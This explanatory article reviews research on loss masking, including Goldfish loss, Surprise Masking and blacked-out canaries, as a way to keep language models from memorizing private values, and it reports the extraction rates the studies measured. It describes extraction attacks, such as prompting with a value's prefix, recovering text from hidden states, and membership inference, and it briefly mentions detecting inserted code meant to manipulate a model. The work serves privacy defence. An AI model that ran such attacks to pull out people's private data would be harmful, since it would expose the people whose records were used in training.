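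Choosing h involves a tradeoff between learning common phrases and protecting short secrets. With h set to 7, the model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power", because the last word always follows the same seven tokens and could be masked every time. Hans and colleagues chose 13, since few ordinary phrases are that long. But in a phone number of 13 tokens or fewer, every hash then includes some of the text before the number. If the number appears in several different documents, its mask changes from one to the next, and the model may train on every digit.

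The method worked well for long passages. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained without masking, memorized 84 of 100 Wikipedia articles after 100 passes over them. The same model trained with one token in four masked memorized none, although it still reproduced scattered sequences about twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles.

In a more realistic test, a 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. When one token in three or four was masked, the model reproduced those passages about as poorly as a model that hadn't trained on them. With one in four masked, 81% of its attempts first went wrong at a masked token. Masking didn't consistently lower benchmark scores, but the model needed more text to reach the same validation loss because fewer tokens counted toward the training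 loss.

### Masking a known secret

A developer who knows where a secret appears in the training data can mask all of it. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, added an invented email signature, with an address and phone number, to 100 Enron emails. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on the emails with and without a mask on the signature, then prompted both versions with the sign-off and the invented name. The model trained without the mask wrote out the full signature in all 100 samples, and the model trained with the mask did so in none. When the prompt was just a single space, the model trained without the mask still produced the signature 47% of the time, while the other never did.

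Finding no verbatim copies in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The test also counted only verbatim copies and used one small model, and the exact position of the secret was known.

In a second experiment, a model learned to respond to a phrase even though the phrase was masked in training. Kosireddy and Lucas inserted "milk represent particular" into 100 emails and ended each email with a sentence announcing a watermark. They masked the phrase but not the sentence. The model never wrote the phrase unprompted in 100 samples, while a model trained without masking wrote it 6% of the time. But when the prompt contained the phrase, the masked model wrote the watermark sentence 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the unmasked one.

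Here the developer wanted the model to connect the masked phrase to what followed, but with private data that connection could leak information. If a mask covers a patient's name but not the diagnosis after it, the model won't produce the name unprompted, but someone who already knows the name could use it to get the diagnosis. This can happen with ordinary facts too, as it did in the models that learned facts about invented authors without training on their names.

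A masked token is also still present in the model's hidden states whenever the model reads it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reconstructs ten-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 small. Its exact-match rate rises from 66.9% to 97.5% as the method considers more candidate tokens. The attack needs the hidden states produced as the model reads the text, so it is a risk for a service that stores or shares them. The result doesn't show that anyone can recover masked training text from the finished weights.

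### Finding secrets by surprise

Most developers don't have a list of the secrets in their data. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, look for text that a reference model finds hard to predict, much as others have masked surprising tokens to limit forgetting. The reference should be a public model that never trained on the private data, so that a customer's password is as unpredictable to it as it would be to a stranger. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, describe four steps:

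1. Divide the text into windows, such as every run of four neighboring tokens.
2. Compute each window's surprise, which is its average loss under the reference model.
3. Set a threshold, either one value for all windows or a rank among neighboring windows.
4. Select the windows whose surprise reaches the threshold.

The software then has to decide which tokens in the selected windows to mask. Suppose each token of a five-token password has a loss of 5, the code around it has a loss of zero, and the threshold is 1. Any four-token window containing a password token averages at least 1.25, so the software selects it. Masking every token in the selected windows would cover the password and three harmless tokens on each side. In their main test, Tyagi and colleagues instead mask a token only if all four windows that contain it are selected, which in this example masks exactly the password. With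 a threshold of 2, this rule would miss the password's first and last tokens.

A final step also masks exact copies of a selected sequence in the same person's records. A language model can copy earlier text, so it predicts the second appearance of a password in a file much more easily than the first. The threshold alone could therefore miss the second one.

### Tests on private values and coding habits

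For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 11,250 coding conversations that taught it to use an unfamiliar software library. In 10,000 of them, the reply contained one of 100 invented private values, and each value appeared 100 times. An attacker then gave the model roughly the first three quarters of a value and sampled 128 continuations. The attack succeeded if any continuation differed from the hidden part by edits totaling no more than 35% of that part's length.

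| Private value | Extracted without a mask | Extracted with Surprise Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Folder paths | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| Account numbers | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Recovery credentials | 74.7% | 0.0% |
| All values | 66.3% | 2.3% |

These results are for the strictest threshold, which masked 98.5% of the private tokens. A perfect mask, made from the known positions of the values, brought extraction to zero, so the remaining 2.3% comes more from imperfect masking than from lucky guesses. Masking the same number of tokens at random left extraction between 66% and 80%. Goldfish loss reduced extraction but made the model much worse at coding.

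Tyagi and colleagues also compared different ways of treating the same selected tokens. The table's last column gives the share of coding tasks solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Treatment of the selected tokens | Values extracted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Train normally | 66.3% | 60.6% |
| Mask the loss | 2.3% | 66.9% |
| Block attention to them | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| Mask the loss and block attention | 4.0% | 67.7% |
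| Scale their gradient to a quarter | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| Delete every example that contains one | 2.0% | 28.0% |

The first two rows average three training runs and the others come from one run each, so small differences mean little. Scaling the gradient to a quarter of its size left almost a third of the values extractable, which is a strong argument against down-weighting secrets. Deleting whole examples protected the values about as well as masking did, but left only 293 examples for training.

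The result for blocking attention is surprising because the model still trained on every private token. A likely explanation is that the model could not attend to a value's earlier tokens when predicting later ones, so it was never trained to continue a value from its beginning, which is what the attacker asks it to do.

A second test concerned habits that could identify a programmer. Ten simulated users each had a harmless quirk, such as ending every Python statement with a semicolon or wrapping expressions in extra parentheses. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model showed the user's quirk in at least one of five solutions on 23.6% of tasks. Surprise Masking cut this to 1.3%, close to the 1.0% with a perfect mask. OpenAI's privacy filter, a model trained to find personal information, had no effect (23.9%) because its categories don't include coding style.

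Masking the same number of tokens at random also reduced the quirks, to 8.5%, so much of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the right tokens. Stricter masks covered more of the quirks, but they lowered the share of tasks solved from 38.3% to 13.9% and made the quirks only slightly rarer.

The mask also worked in both tests with a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch. In the test of private values, extraction fell from 97% to 2% at the strictest setting. However, all the measurements of coding ability used the same library, so they provide little evidence of how much the mask reduces performance elsewhere.

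### Where specialized detectors do better

Code suits this kind of masking because most of it is predictable and passwords aren't. In other text, the mask would also cover useful but unfamiliar facts, such as a schoolteacher's surname in a local history, and it can miss private facts made of ordinary words.

Tyagi and colleagues tested how well surprise finds private text that a developer wants to delete from a dataset. On credentials in real code, Surprise Masking had an F1 score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect. It beat two scanners based on fixed rules but lost to OpenAI's filter and to CredSweeper, a more sophisticated tool from Samsung. It ranked a credential character above an ordinary one 90% of the time, but ordinary characters are so common that any useful threshold also flagged too much harmless code.

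On a broad collection of personal information, the best version of Surprise Masking scored 0.29. The privacy filter scored 0.33 with its default settings and 0.51 with a tuned threshold, and a detector trained for the task scored 0.79. Surprise Masking did better at finding useless lines of code that an attacker had inserted to manipulate a model. It scored 0.64 on a reconstruction of an earlier benchmark, while a method designed for that problem had a published score of 0.24.

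Another test measured how often an attacker could identify the person described in a transcript. The attacker succeeded 90% of the time with light masking based on surprise and 45% of the time with light masking based on the privacy filter. The rate fell to 7% when a language model rewrote the whole document. Masking based on surprise can miss details such as a job, a town and an age, which may each be unsurprising but can together identify one person.

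### Why hiding a secret from the prompt can backfire

A secret can appear in the prompt, the reply or both, and this can matter more than how often it appears. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, studied this at OpenAI with canaries, invented training records that each contain a known secret. After training, they checked whether the model favored the secret over other candidates. If the secret ranks r-th among N candidates by probability, its exposure is

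exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

With 20,000 candidates, a secret ranked first has the maximum exposure of 14.29. A secret ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1, and half of all secrets would rank above it by chance.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, to respond to a screenshot with a reference code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. The code was always in the reply, where the loss was computed. The researchers left the code visible in the training screenshots for one copy and blacked it out for the other. They then tested both copies with the code hidden.

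When the code was visible in training, median exposure was only 1.39 after 128 appearances, a rank of about 7,600 out of 20,000, which is not far from chance. When the code was blacked out, median exposure reached the maximum after four appearances. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern on written bank queries. Its median exposure was below 1.2 after 64 appearances of visible codes, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances of blacked-out ones.

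When a token counts toward the loss, training pushes the model toward it with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A model that can see the code soon learns to copy it with a probability near 1, so the push nearly vanishes and training does little to link the code to the rest of the record. If the code is hidden, the model starts by giving each correct digit of a random number a probability of about 10%, so the push is about 0.9. The model can then reduce the loss only by storing the link between the record and the code in its weights.

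Schwarzschild and colleagues confirmed the copying by swapping in a different code at test time. The models trained on visible codes wrote the new code in every bank query and in 91.2% of the screenshots. Codes disguised in the prompt, for example as binary, generally had exposure between the two extremes. The model memorized a code more when it was harder to work out from the prompt.

In these experiments, a model trained on a reply containing a secret is less likely to memorize it if the prompt also contains a masked copy. A developer who scrubs personal data from users' messages but overlooks it in the replies would remove this protection, so it is safer to mask or remove the secret in the reply as well. The results also indicate that chat replies quoting the user mostly teach a model to copy rather than to invent user messages, at least when the quoted text is a short code.

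### Why a few missed copies matter

A single appearance can be enough for a model to partly memorize a secret found only in replies. In the screenshot task, a blacked-out code that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.11, or 6.99 when the training data also contained other canaries that appeared more often. An exposure of 6.99 corresponds to a rank of about 160 among 20,000 candidates. An attacker couldn't get the code just by asking for it, but would have far fewer candidates to try.

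The share of private tokens that a mask covers can therefore be misleading. Suppose that 100 secrets appear 100 times each and a mask misses 5% of the copies. If the missed copies all belong to the same five secrets, the other 95 are fully covered. If the missed copies are spread evenly, every secret has five uncovered copies, which could put all 100 at risk, since four were enough to bring the typical screenshot code to the maximum. In the coding test, a looser threshold that covered 59% of the private tokens still left 32.7% of the values extractable.

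This is the main reason to extend the mask to repeated copies. The canary results suggest that some missed copies are less dangerous than others, because a model can copy a value from earlier in the same context instead of memorizing it. A missed copy is most likely to be memorized when the file contains no other copy.

### Private data that appears only in the input

Masking the whole prompt should prevent a model from learning to write the names in it, unless training on the reply teaches it those names indirectly. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied personal data that appears only in a model's inputs, not in its training targets. In one task, models read German hospital reports and wrote follow-up plans. If the loss is computed only on the plans, the patients' names in the reports are masked.

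The attacker gave a model the 50 tokens that came before a name in a training report, plus the name's first character, and checked whether the model completed the name. The table shows how many names each model completed, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (average of five runs) | 25 (15) | 46 (14) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
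| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

After fine-tuning, the smaller models completed more names, but the number of distinct names barely rose, and the larger models completed fewer names. Without the first character, the 1B and 3B models completed no more names than before fine-tuning. On invented financial documents, the attack recovered 3,601 names after fine-tuning, up from 3,402, but the number of distinct names fell from 1,758 to 1,720. Leakage from the inputs was therefore small and inconsistent in these tests.

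The figures before fine-tuning are a baseline for guessing, because those models had never seen the private hospital reports. Given a prompt that described the attack as a data recovery task, the fine-tuned 1B model produced about 17,700 different names that appear in the hospital data. The original model produced about 17,300 with the same prompt, so nearly all of these matches were probably common names.

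Fine-tuning made the correct names more probable. This could mean that the model remembered particular patients, or that it learned how hospital reports use names in general. A test on patients whose reports the model hadn't seen would help separate the two explanations. Szep and colleagues found that the model memorized names in the report headers, which were irrelevant to the task, only when the learning rate was ten times higher.

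### A measured reduction without a formal bound

A developer can report how much a mask reduced extraction under a particular attack, but can't derive a limit on what other attacks might recover. Differential privacy provides such a limit by restricting each training example's influence on the weights and adding random noise to the updates, so that the finished model is provably almost the same with or without any one example.

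Szep and colleagues found differentially private training unstable and sensitive to its settings. Its guarantee applies to each record separately, so it can fail to protect a name that appears in many records. In their hospital test, it still reduced the number of names the 1B model completed from 46 to 27, close to the 25 the model could guess before fine-tuning.

Tyagi and colleagues state that Surprise Masking offers no formal privacy guarantee, because a model might still learn a masked secret from context or from other copies. They do prove a narrower result. If the windows have n tokens and the threshold is τ, any span of m tokens that stays wholly unmasked, with m at least n, has a probability under the reference model of at least

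exp(−nτ⌈m/n⌉)

where ⌈m/n⌉ is m/n rounded up. For windows of four tokens, a threshold of 2 and a span of eight tokens, this is e⁻¹⁶. Someone sampling from the reference model in the same context would need about 8.9 million attempts or fewer, on average, to produce the span. The mask therefore leaves only text that the public model could already have produced with that much effort.

The result doesn't limit what the newly trained model might reveal, since training on the unmasked span could make the model far more likely to produce it. The result also doesn't cover the rule Tyagi and colleagues used in their main tests, which requires several windows to agree.

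Preventing a model from reciting a text also doesn't hide that the text was in its training data. Hans and colleagues found that membership inference, an attack that tries to detect this, worked almost as well against models trained with Goldfish loss as against ordinary ones. Three quarters of the tokens still counted toward the loss, and a model usually assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. The presence of a patient's record in a dataset about one disease could itself be private.

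Measured reductions in memorization also depend on when the canaries appear in training and how the learning rate changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B the same redacted canaries eight times each. At a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 for canaries that appeared early in training and 13.29 for those that appeared late. When the learning rate fell during training, early canaries had the higher exposure, 8.76 compared with 1.32 for late ones. A developer who planted canaries only near the end of such a run could conclude that the model memorizes almost nothing, even though secrets from the beginning were much more exposed.
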